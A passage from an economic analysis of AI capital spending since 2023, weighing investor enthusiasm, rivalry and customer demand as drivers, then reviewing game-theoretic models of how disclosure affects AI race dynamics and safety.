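Governments can make a similar mistake about a rival without encouragement from investors. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

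Using satellite photographs, the agencies corrected their estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers by September 1961, and the United States was already ahead. Yet American missile spending did not collapse as telecoms investment later did. The Kennedy administration expanded the programme, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that this was more than the country needed. He explained that in 1961 nobody could be sure how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

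Some of the technology had other uses. Atlas and Titan missiles carried American astronauts into orbit, and reconnaissance satellites were later used to check compliance with arms-control treaties. But the Soviet Union, which really had been behind, built missiles rapidly in the 1960s, partly in response to the American programme. By about 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

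## What do spending, share prices, revenue and capability show since 2023?

Investors, rivals and customers could each be driving AI spending, and each would produce a different pattern. If shareholders' hopes drive it, companies should plan to spend less after their share prices fall over their spending. If rivalry drives it, a company's budget should respond to its rivals' plans even when its own share price and sales are unchanged. If capability and demand drive it, budgets should follow what customers use and pay for.

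These explanations are usually hard to tell apart, because strong demand raises sales, share prices and rivals' budgets together. The most useful evidence comes from times when these three moved in different directions. Forecasts of capital spending are better evidence than actual spending, because companies order chips and buildings long in advance and may keep paying for them after they lose confidence.

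### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

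Companies bought more chips after the crash, although investors seemed to think they would buy fewer if good AI needed fewer. Within two weeks of the crash, Meta had kept its plan to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, Alphabet had announced $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. By Wachter and Wachter's count, they went on to spend $72 billion, $91 billion and $132 billion.

This is weaker evidence against shareholder pressure than it looks, because the shareholders who panicked mostly owned the company selling the chips, not the companies buying them. Meta's shareholders didn't seem to be pressing it to stop building, since its shares rose slightly that day, as did Amazon's. Microsoft fell only about 2% and Alphabet about 4%.

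The DeepSeek episode also fits the demand explanation. As the news spread, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the "Jevons paradox", named after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If the cost of an AI task halves and customers then want three times as many tasks, total spending rises by half. But a company worried about a cheap new competitor would also have kept building, so the episode does little to show whether demand or rivalry explains the spending.

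### Budgets that rose after share prices fell

Shareholders had helped to stop one build-out shortly before the boom. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day after the company forecast capex of up to $39 billion for 2023, partly for AI. Meta lowered the forecast repeatedly over the following year and spent $28 billion. Its shares rose 23% in February 2023, when it announced the second cut along with other good news. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he could have ignored the other shareholders, and Meta's shrinking revenue in late 2022 gave him another reason to cut spending.

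Since then, falling share prices have not had the same effect. Alphabet's shares fell 7% after it announced its $75 billion budget in February 2025, but it went on to spend $91 billion. Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025, when it warned that its spending would grow even faster. Three months later, it forecast spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, and its shares rose 10%.

The forecasts for 2026 kept rising during the year:

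| Forecast of 2026 capex, $ billion | Early 2026 | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |

Microsoft is left out because its forecasts may cover different periods. In April it forecast $190 billion, and in October it forecast about $170 billion for the calendar year.

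Amazon is the clearest case. Its shares fell about 6% the day after it announced the $200 billion plan in February, and in July it raised the plan by 10%. In between, sales growth at AWS, its cloud business, rose from 28% in the first quarter to 37% in the second. Amazon's managers therefore had new information about customer demand as well as shareholders' negative reaction when they raised the plan.

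In April, Alphabet and Meta raised their spending forecasts on the same day. Alphabet's shares rose almost 7% in after-hours trading and Meta's fell more than 6%, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*. Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 63%. Zuckerberg replied "That's a very technical question" when an analyst asked what signs would tell him that Meta was on the way to a healthy return.

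Shareholders evidently favored capex where they could see customers paying and objected to it only where they could not. Alphabet, whose shares had risen, raised the middle of its capex forecast range by another 8% by October. Meta, whose shares had fallen, raised the middle of its range by less than 4% and did not raise the top. Shareholders may have restrained Meta somewhat, although Alphabet also had stronger sales.

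Over the whole year, the midpoint of the spending forecast rose by 10% at Amazon, 11% at Alphabet and 12% at Meta. Higher component prices could explain why such different businesses raised their forecasts by similar amounts, even if they weren't matching one another. Nadella attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion, or 13%, to higher component prices, and Meta also cited them. If the other companies faced similar price rises, they could have raised their forecasts by 10–12% without planning any more data centres.

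### Alphabet's 13% fall

The largest share price fall came during the October results season, when Alphabet closed down 12.64% on 29 October (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). The company had reported quarterly capex of $51.4 billion, more than double the $24 billion of a year earlier, and its free cash flow had become more negative.

Investors had several other things to be unhappy about. Growth in search advertising had slowed for a second quarter, from 19% to 17% and then 12%, and an $8.7 billion paper loss on investments had cut earnings. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors called the cloud results good and added, "The problem is everything else" (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The analyst Luke Lango thought investors were punishing Alphabet for building "with shareholders' money instead of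 its own cash". A one-day price change can't show whether investors were reacting to search, as Wagner suggests, or to financing, as Lango does.

In June, Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. That would pay for about five months of capital spending at the third-quarter rate, even if the share price later fell.

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, repeated on the results call that capex would "increase significantly" in 2027, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. She had made a similar forecast in April, so she was not responding to the fall in Alphabet's share price. Amazon's case is a little more informative because its managers knew how shareholders had just treated a rival with similar plans. Amazon reported after the market closed on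 the day Alphabet's shares fell sharply, and it still kept its $220 billion plan and promised markedly more for 2027. But its managers had probably settled the budget before that day.

The other results don't follow a simple rule. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's shares first rose more than 5% after hours, although its free cash flow had turned negative and it had raised the low end of its capital spending forecast. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Meta's shares later fell. Microsoft's shares rose; the company was still generating more cash than it spent and had beaten forecasts for cloud growth.

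### The sell-off of November and December

The selling soon spread beyond single companies. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and technology shares fell again on 4 December.

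The hyperscalers have not published a full round of forecasts since then. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in, so the hyperscalers' results early in 2027 will be a better test of shareholder pressure than anything in 2025 or most of 2026. If Alphabet cut its spending plans while its cloud sales kept doubling, pressure from shareholders or lenders would be the most likely cause. If Microsoft, which still has cash to spare, then cut its plans too with no change in its own orders, rivalry would be a plausible reason.

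Some commentators think only shareholders can stop the spending. Hoffman (2026), for example, argues in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them* that the companies will not stop by themselves. This does not imply that shareholders' hopes drive the spending, because companies could be spending for other reasons and still have to stop if shareholders withdrew their support.

### Why a raised budget does not reveal its cause

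Amazon in 2026, and Alphabet and Meta in 2025, raised their spending even though it had made their share prices fall. This contradicts the simple version of shareholder pressure, in which a company spends less when its spending lowers its share price. Each company might have raised its budget even more if its shares had risen, but shareholders' disapproval was clearly not enough to reverse the plans.

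A company worried about its rivals would be expected to raise capex even after its share price fell. If Amazon's managers think that falling behind Alphabet would lose them customers for years, they have as much reason to build after the fall as before it. Managers who see customers waiting for capacity would also keep building. Raising capex after a fall therefore counts against simple shareholder pressure but does not distinguish rivalry from demand.

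Investors' expectations could also matter in a subtler way. Managers may spend on AI despite shareholders' complaints today because they believe the same shareholders would punish them much more in three years for having missed it. Forecasts and share prices cannot rule this out, because they would look the same if rivalry were driving the spending.

Executives' explanations also leave the question open. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. 鲍 reports that Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead.

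Suppose a company would waste $100 billion by building for demand that never comes, but would lose $300 billion by failing to build for demand that does. It should build if it thinks the demand is more than 25% likely, because 0.25 × 300 equals 0.75 × 100. Such a company will often build things it expects not to need. Whether investor expectations are driving that decision depends on the source of the $300 billion loss. It could be missed profit from customers nobody else would serve, business that a rival would take, or a penalty from disappointed investors. Pichai's remark fits all three, though he also said that Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity, which would make over-investing cheaper.

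*Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) calls the situation "a game of chicken nobody can quit". In game theory, chicken differs from a race that everyone must match. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to swerve if sure that the other will not. An AI company in a game of chicken should therefore cut its budget once it is convinced that its rivals will never cut theirs. Alphabet's trillion dollars of published commitments would then lead competitors to build less, but there is no sign of that so far.

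### Customers, revenue and shortages

The case for fundamentals is much stronger than it was in 2023. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Nolan reports that quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

Cloud companies also have large backlogs of signed orders. Microsoft's rose 73% in a year to $677 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Google Cloud's was $462 billion in April, and Alphabet expected just over half of it to become revenue within two years. With AWS's $578 billion, the three backlogs total about $1.7 trillion. Some of these orders come from AI labs that depend on investors. Herrera reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's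 computing by May 2033, however little it uses.

Capacity shortages are harder to fake than orders. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, predicted in April that the company would be short of capacity throughout 2026, and in October demand still exceeded supply. D'Innocenzio quotes Jassy as saying that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". That is about 6,000 chips a day.

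A shortage can exaggerate demand, because customers who fear they won't get enough may order more than they need. Telecoms companies in the 1990s also reported that they could not build fast enough, but they were mostly reporting forecasts of traffic, and much of their fibre remained unused. Paying customers are already using the AI processors that Oracle and AWS describe.

The mix of Microsoft's spending also points to present demand. About three quarters of its capex in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Cailian Press's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). A company investing mainly for the 2030s would spend more on land, buildings and power. Microsoft's capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, about $5 billion less than analysts had predicted, because of the late deliveries mentioned earlier and not because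 the company had become less willing to invest.

If budgets simply followed sales, companies with faster-growing AI businesses should raise theirs by more. Three companies are too few to prove this, but the comparison is instructive:

| | Planned growth in capex, 2025–2026 | Revenue growth, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 120% | 103% (Google Cloud) |
| Meta | 94% | 26% (whole company) |
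| Amazon | 67% | 39% (AWS) |

Alphabet and Amazon are in the expected order. Meta is the exception, because it has nearly doubled its capex without a large cloud business through which to rent out the computing. Its advertising benefits from AI, and Muse needs a lot of computing, but Meta is betting more than the other two on revenue it has yet to earn. If beliefs about rivals or a future prize are driving any company's spending, it is most likely Meta's.

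### What the models can do

Capability has also grown quickly, so the boom is not just talk. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

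Investors who bet in early 2025 that models would improve a great deal were right about the improvement. A model that can finish three days of a programmer's work is a different product from one that can finish an hour's. But a longer time horizon does not automatically bring in revenue, and software is unusually easy for a computer to check.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, predicted the reverse. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), he argued that the industry had reached "peak GenAI". He reasoned that models of the current kind will always make mistakes because they predict likely text without understanding it, and that adding chips and data brings smaller and smaller improvements. If so, no amount of building could make them capable enough to justify the spending. He concluded that the boom was a speculative bubble close to bursting.

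Storm was right that returns to scale diminish, at least by one measure. A well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing, found that prediction error falls roughly with the 0.05th power of the computing used in training, so ten times as much computing cuts the error by only about 11%.

But small improvements in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete, so time horizons can keep doubling even if each reduction in error is harder than the last.

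Storm's forecast has not held up well in the year since. Time horizons kept lengthening, and customers paid for the results. AI shares fell in late 2026, but even after the fall on 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly above its level at the end of November 2025. A crash might still come, possibly for reasons he gave, such as debt or costs that outrun revenue. But AI kept improving, so a crash would not show that progress stopped in 2025.

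### Does the spending buy the capability?

Storm's doubt that building more data centres is what improves models has held up better than the rest of his argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were more capable than any competitor's, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations each.

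By a rough calculation, that is small beside the industry's budgets. A good AI chip of 2023 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 70 million hours, or 50,000 chips about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Anthropic's commitments for future computing and other purchases are more than 6,000 times as large.

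The rest of the computing goes mostly on experiments and on running models for customers. The claim that spending can make optimism come true is stronger if computing directly produces capability, because a company could then take the lead by outspending its rivals. If algorithms matter more, a competitor with better ones can catch up on a smaller budget, as DeepSeek seemed to do in 2025. In that case, a company would be largely mistaken to fear that it must match every rival's data centre to keep its models competitive, though it might still lose customers if it lacked the computing to serve them.

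Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Spending could therefore still produce capability indirectly, but with a less predictable return. Subhani cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Because computing and algorithms are both improving so fast, we cannot tell from the rise in capability alone how much of it came from the extra capex.

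Financial markets react to new models, though not always in the expected direction. The fall in bond yields that Caballero cites comes from Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examined major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on both government and corporate bonds fell and tended to stay lower for weeks. If investors had taken the releases as a sign of much faster growth, yields should have risen, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save.

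Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may have lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or may have come to think extreme outcomes less likely, whether human extinction or an economy without scarcity. Caballero attributes the fall to expectations of a wealthier future with more saving. Whichever is right, the study is evidence that news about capability moves prices, but not that investors had become more optimistic about growth, which an explanation based purely on enthusiasm would require.

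### Working back from investment to productivity

Wachter and Wachter estimate that productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the companies' spending.

They start with the five companies' capex of $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year and that the companies were only replacing that quarter. The companies must then have owned $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion, of equipment. In the model, if AI becomes m times as productive, the companies will want m times as much equipment, because that is the most profitable amount.

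Between 2024 and 2027, the companies must therefore pay for three things:

- replacing the old equipment in the first year, which costs $155 billion
- expanding from $620 billion of equipment to m times as much
- replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

Wachter and Wachter add up actual and expected capex for the four years and get $2,452 billion. With I for that total, K for the original $620 billion and δ for the 25% that wears out, the equation gives

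m = (I / K + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ) = (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies would then own about $1,670 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this jump in productivity would add about five percentage points to American economic growth by 2030, even without another breakthrough. But almost 45% of the investment in the calculation is their own estimate for 2027. If capex in 2027 only equalled their 2026 figure, m would be about 2.4.

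The calculation assumes that each company buys equipment until the last dollar spent only just pays for itself by producing something useful. In a contest, that dollar also brings in revenue taken from a rival, so the company will buy more equipment than productivity alone justifies. An economist who ignores the contest will mistake the extra spending for a sign of better technology.

The BIS estimates of overbuilding show how much this could matter. Suppose that companies invested the efficient amount before 2024 and 1.5 times that amount from 2024 to 2027. The efficient total would be $1,635 billion, and the same formula would give a productivity factor of 1.9. If they instead invested three times the efficient amount from 2024 to 2027, the factor would be only 1.2, and competition would explain nearly all of the apparent leap in productivity.

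Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem and the possibility of a bubble, and compare the build-out with winner-take-all races for inventions. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each company separately, as though it expected to be the only survivor. The factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so no single company is responsible for the result. However, at most one of the five companies can be the only survivor, so their expectations could each be reasonable and still add up to more revenue than exists.

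Cheap capital could also distort the result. The formula assumes that investors require the same return before and after the jump in productivity, and Wachter and Wachter use 15%. If enthusiasm had reduced the required return to 10%, companies would want about 22% more equipment at any level of productivity, and the factor needed to explain their spending would fall from 2.7 to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think required returns have, if anything, risen.

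Because the result assumes that companies are not racing, it can't be used to test whether they are. It is best read as a measure of what companies seem to believe if that assumption holds.

### A bubble test that nobody has run

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (May 2026) proposes five kinds of evidence for judging whether AI is a bubble: how exposed each company is to AI, what its shares are worth given its expected cash flow, whether prices are growing explosively, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its capex can pay for itself. The paper concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". It places the greatest risk in private AI labs, companies that sell simple applications, and speculative data centres, rather than in the leading chip and cloud companies.

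That conclusion is a judgement based on existing evidence. The paper presents no new estimates and leaves the statistical tests to later research, so it would be wrong to cite it as having found a bubble.

Some of the tests would not work well for AI anyway. One common method is to check whether prices grow at an accelerating rate. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so its value could rise explosively even if the ratio of its value to its revenue stayed constant. According to the paper, such tests cannot distinguish explosive growth in prices from explosive growth in fundamentals.

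Its payback test is more useful for judging capex. Revenue must cover the equipment's yearly depreciation, its running costs and the return that investors require. For example, data centres might cost $100 billion upfront and $10 billion a year to run, with a required return of 10%. They would then need revenue of $40 billion a year (20 + 10 + 10) if the equipment lasted five years, or about $53 billion if it lasted three. Oracle's renewals are encouraging about how long equipment lasts, because chips at least four years old went for higher prices than before, but they took place during a shortage.

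### How to measure the effect of a rival

To find out whether Amazon spends more because Alphabet does, a researcher needs an event that changes Alphabet's spending but gives Amazon no other reason to change its own. Seeing their budgets rise together is not enough. Both companies sell to the same kinds of customer and buy from the same suppliers, so their budgets would move together even if neither company responded to the other.

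Economists have looked for such events in other industries. *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?* (Leary and Roberts, 2014) used the part of a company's share price movement that neither the market nor its industry could explain, which a failed product or a lawsuit might cause. It found that after such a shock to one company, its competitors changed how they financed themselves. Smaller, less successful companies followed the leaders, but not the other way round. The study examined debt and shares rather than building.

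In *Learning from Peers' Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (2014), Foucault and Frésard found that a company's capital spending was about 6% higher when its competitors' share prices were higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation). The effect was stronger where managers seemed to have less information of their own, which suggests that they were learning about demand from competitors' share prices. In *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (2021), Bustamante and Frésard found that companies also invest more when their competitors do, especially in concentrated markets.

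These results make it plausible that AI companies influence one another, but they do not show that fear is driving a race. If Amazon's managers raise their budget because they infer from Alphabet's success that customers want more computing, they are responding to information about demand. To identify rivalry, a study would have to distinguish between what a company learns from a competitor's spending and what it stands to lose because of that spending.

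No published study appears to have done this for AI capex, and it would be difficult. Only a handful of companies matter, and the boom has lasted only a few years. Amazon and Alphabet both own part of Anthropic, so news about one is often news about the other. And if one company cancels an order for chips, its rivals can buy them, which might raise their spending regardless of what they believe.

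On 21 October 2026, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over an old privacy scandal. Neither the scandal nor the penalty is related to demand for AI. Meta plans to appeal, but if the penalty stands and Meta cuts its capital spending to pay it, researchers might be able to see whether close competitors such as Alphabet change their plans more than companies like Oracle that hardly compete with Meta. So far, Meta has not cut its capital spending forecast.

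## What information slows a race, and what speeds it up?

Companies and investors learn about one another largely from public announcements, such as capital spending forecasts, earnings calls and AI models' scores on benchmark tests. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) showed why people who want to act like everyone else give such announcements more weight than their accuracy deserves.

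### Why announcements count for too much

In the model, each person wants her action to fit some fact, such as how much customers will spend on AI, and also to be close to what everyone else does. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching the others. She sees a public signal with precision α and a private one with precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. In the only equilibrium, the public signal has a weight of

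α / (α + β(1 − r))

and the private signal has the rest. If the two are equally precise, someone who cares only about the facts (r = 0) gives the public signal a weight of 0.5. With r at 0.8, the weight is 0.83.

Suppose an earnings call points to AI revenue of $100 billion and an investor's own research points to $120 billion. Her best estimate is $110 billion. She expects other people's research to average $110 billion, but they also heard the call, so she expects their estimates to average $105 billion. Her guess about what they think others estimate is even closer to $100 billion. With r at 0.8, she acts as if revenue will be $103.3 billion, although she believes it will probably be higher.

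Mistakes in private research largely cancel out across many investors, but a mistake in an announcement pushes them all in the same direction. If the call is $10 billion too optimistic, the average investor is off by $5 billion when r is 0 and by $8.3 billion when r is 0.8.

An imprecise announcement can therefore be worse than none. In the model, when r = 0.8, a new announcement raises the average squared error if it is less than 60% as precise as each person's private information. Making an existing announcement more precise raises the error only while the announcement is less than 12% as precise as that private information, and this limit is at most 12.5% for any value of r. The low limit supports Lars Svensson's reply, whose subtitle calls the model "Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con".

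Investors who plan to sell soon have a strong reason to match other investors. *Listening to the Noise in Financial Markets* (2023) explains that short-term traders overweight noisy public information because the next traders will have seen it too. They are likely to treat capex guidance this way. Amazon's forecast is good evidence of what Amazon will spend this year and much weaker evidence of what customers will want in 2029, but every investor knows that the others have read it. A benchmark score likewise measures performance on a test more accurately than it predicts revenue. On an earnings call, one vague answer about returns can move a share price because all the analysts hear it at once.

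Companies may react differently from their shareholders. Morris and Shin found that when people do best by doing less of something as others do more of it, they give too much weight to private information, because they want to avoid doing what everyone else does. A company in the Tullock contest is in this position when its rivals already spend a lot. Optimistic guidance from Alphabet might then make investors more eager to fund data centres while giving Amazon a reason to build fewer. Morris and Shin also quote Paul Krugman's worry in 2001 that companies were starting to copy the "hair-trigger behavior of financial investors". If companies do that, guidance would push them and investors the same way.

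### Learning where a rival stands

Overweighting increases the response to both good and bad news. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compares teams that know different amounts about one another to test whether news about a rival makes a race more dangerous.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

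If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows even its own capability, each expects to win half the time. Lowering safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also raise the chance that the team causes a disaster by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so both teams choose full safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team takes large risks because it will probably lose anyway, and the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one always wins and sets its safety level equal to its lead. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster. Three quarters of the time, the lead is less than 1, so the winner usually takes some risk.

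| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and μ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors point out an exception, shown in the last column. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

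The result also depends on the stronger team winning for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the same kind of race. If one side's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, is ahead by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how strongly a lead affects who wins. At m = 0 the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and a 99% chance at m = 50.

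Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding for close rivals. If two sides know they are level and neither gains from the other's success, both choose full safety in this model when m is 2 or less. Above that, they choose a safety level of 2/m. The chance of disaster is then one third at m = 3 and two thirds at m = 6, whereas disaster would be certain in both cases without luck.

A side that learns its rival's capability may discover that the two are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that openness makes the race safer than private information does, except when the race is highly decisive. In their illustration, this reverses when m, which measures decisiveness, rises above about 6. Learning only one's own capability never makes the race safer.

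Knowing a rival's prospects can change whether someone contributes to a race. Albert Einstein regretted his role in the atomic bomb and later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that leading AI labs were publishing capabilities results while still investing in safety, contrary to the earlier model's prediction. They recommend openness mainly for the early, uncertain stages of a technology and warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

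Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Models lose most of their value within a year and competitors often catch up, which suggests that small leads matter little and that openness would help slow the race. But small leads would matter more if a slightly better model let its owner develop the next one much faster. In that case, a disclosure that calms competitors one year might alarm them a few years later.

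### A warning that also reveals progress

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Whatever Anthropic's motive, the disclosure alerted defenders to the need for repairs and competitors to what Anthropic's model could do.

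*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found verifiable evidence of danger and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets outside defenders reduce the danger, but a rival also sees it and decides whether to bring forward its own research. The rival can check the danger but cannot see how advanced the lab is. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced labs, the warning also suggests that the lab is advanced.

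That news affects the rival in two ways. Confirmed danger makes rushing riskier, but an advanced competitor makes catching up more valuable, as long as the rival still has a chance to win the market. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the probability that the lab is advanced is above u, the level at which it is indifferent between speeding up and not.

Publishing costs the lab something, because it has to verify the finding and remove details that attackers could use. That cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. The lab's reward for warning is b, which includes its own benefit from a lower risk of an accident and any outside payment or publicity. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses K_H and a less advanced lab loses a smaller amount, K_L, because it has less of a lead to protect. If a warning triggers pursuit with probability x, the share of labs that warn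 is

(b − K_H × x) / C for advanced labs, and (b − K_L × x) / C for the others.

Suppose K_H is 2, K_L is 1, C is 5 and the reward is 1.2. Of the labs with dangerous findings, a share q of 60% are advanced, and u is 50%. If the rival never responded to warnings, 24% of both groups would warn. A warning would then have a 60% chance of coming from an advanced lab, so the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always responded, no advanced lab would warn, and the rival would have nothing to chase. In equilibrium it responds some of the time, with probability

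x = b / b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

With these numbers b† is 4, so x is 0.3. If b were 4 or more, the rival would always respond. The next table shows the effect of doubling the reward to encourage more warnings.

| | Reward of 1.2 | Reward of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn | 12% | 24% |
| Less advanced labs that warn | 18% | 36% |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab | 50% | 50% |
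| Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads to pursuit | 4.3% | 17.3% |

Doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one triggers pursuit, so pursuit quadruples. Someone who studied only the published warnings would miss this, because the warnings would be as accurate as before and come from the same mix of labs. The mix stays exactly the same only because the model has one rival with one threshold. If rivals faced different costs of speeding up, a higher reward would shift the mix somewhat toward advanced labs, but pursuit would still increase.

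If the reward is no greater than K_L, there is also a second equilibrium in which no lab warns, because each expects its rival to treat any warning as a sign of great progress. Ding considers this silence fragile because less advanced labs would gain from breaking it in more circumstances than advanced ones, so the first warning would not alarm a rival that understood this.

Some warnings don't make the rival speed up. In the example, if the danger were serious enough to raise u from 50% to 70%, the rival would keep to its planned pace after every warning. A lead it could never close would also discourage it from speeding up.

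### When warnings still make everyone safer

In Ding's model, a lab that receives no outside reward for warning pays for the verification and may lose business to a faster rival. Its only gain is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, so it will warn only if the defenders' work reduces that risk by more than the expected pursuit adds. Unsubsidised warnings therefore lower the chance of an accident, even though some of them speed up the race.

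Suppose the defenders' response to a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 6. A warning then helps on balance if it triggers pursuit less than half the time. If the reward for warning is 1.2, each warning lowers the risk by 1.2 points on average, but if the reward is 2.4, each warning raises the risk by 0.6 points. A modest reward can still be useful because a lab ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. The safest total reward in this example is 1. If the lab's own stake in avoiding an accident provides 0.3 of that, 0.7 is left for an outside subsidy.

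The reassurance fails if warnings bring other benefits. Ding mentions publicity and legal protection, which work like subsidies. If Altman was right that danger makes good marketing, a lab might publish a warning that makes an accident more likely. A warning that impressed investors and lowered the lab's cost of capital would have the same effect, although the model doesn't include investors. A lab might also publish a warning to protect its own users, even if the warning sped up the race and endangered other people.

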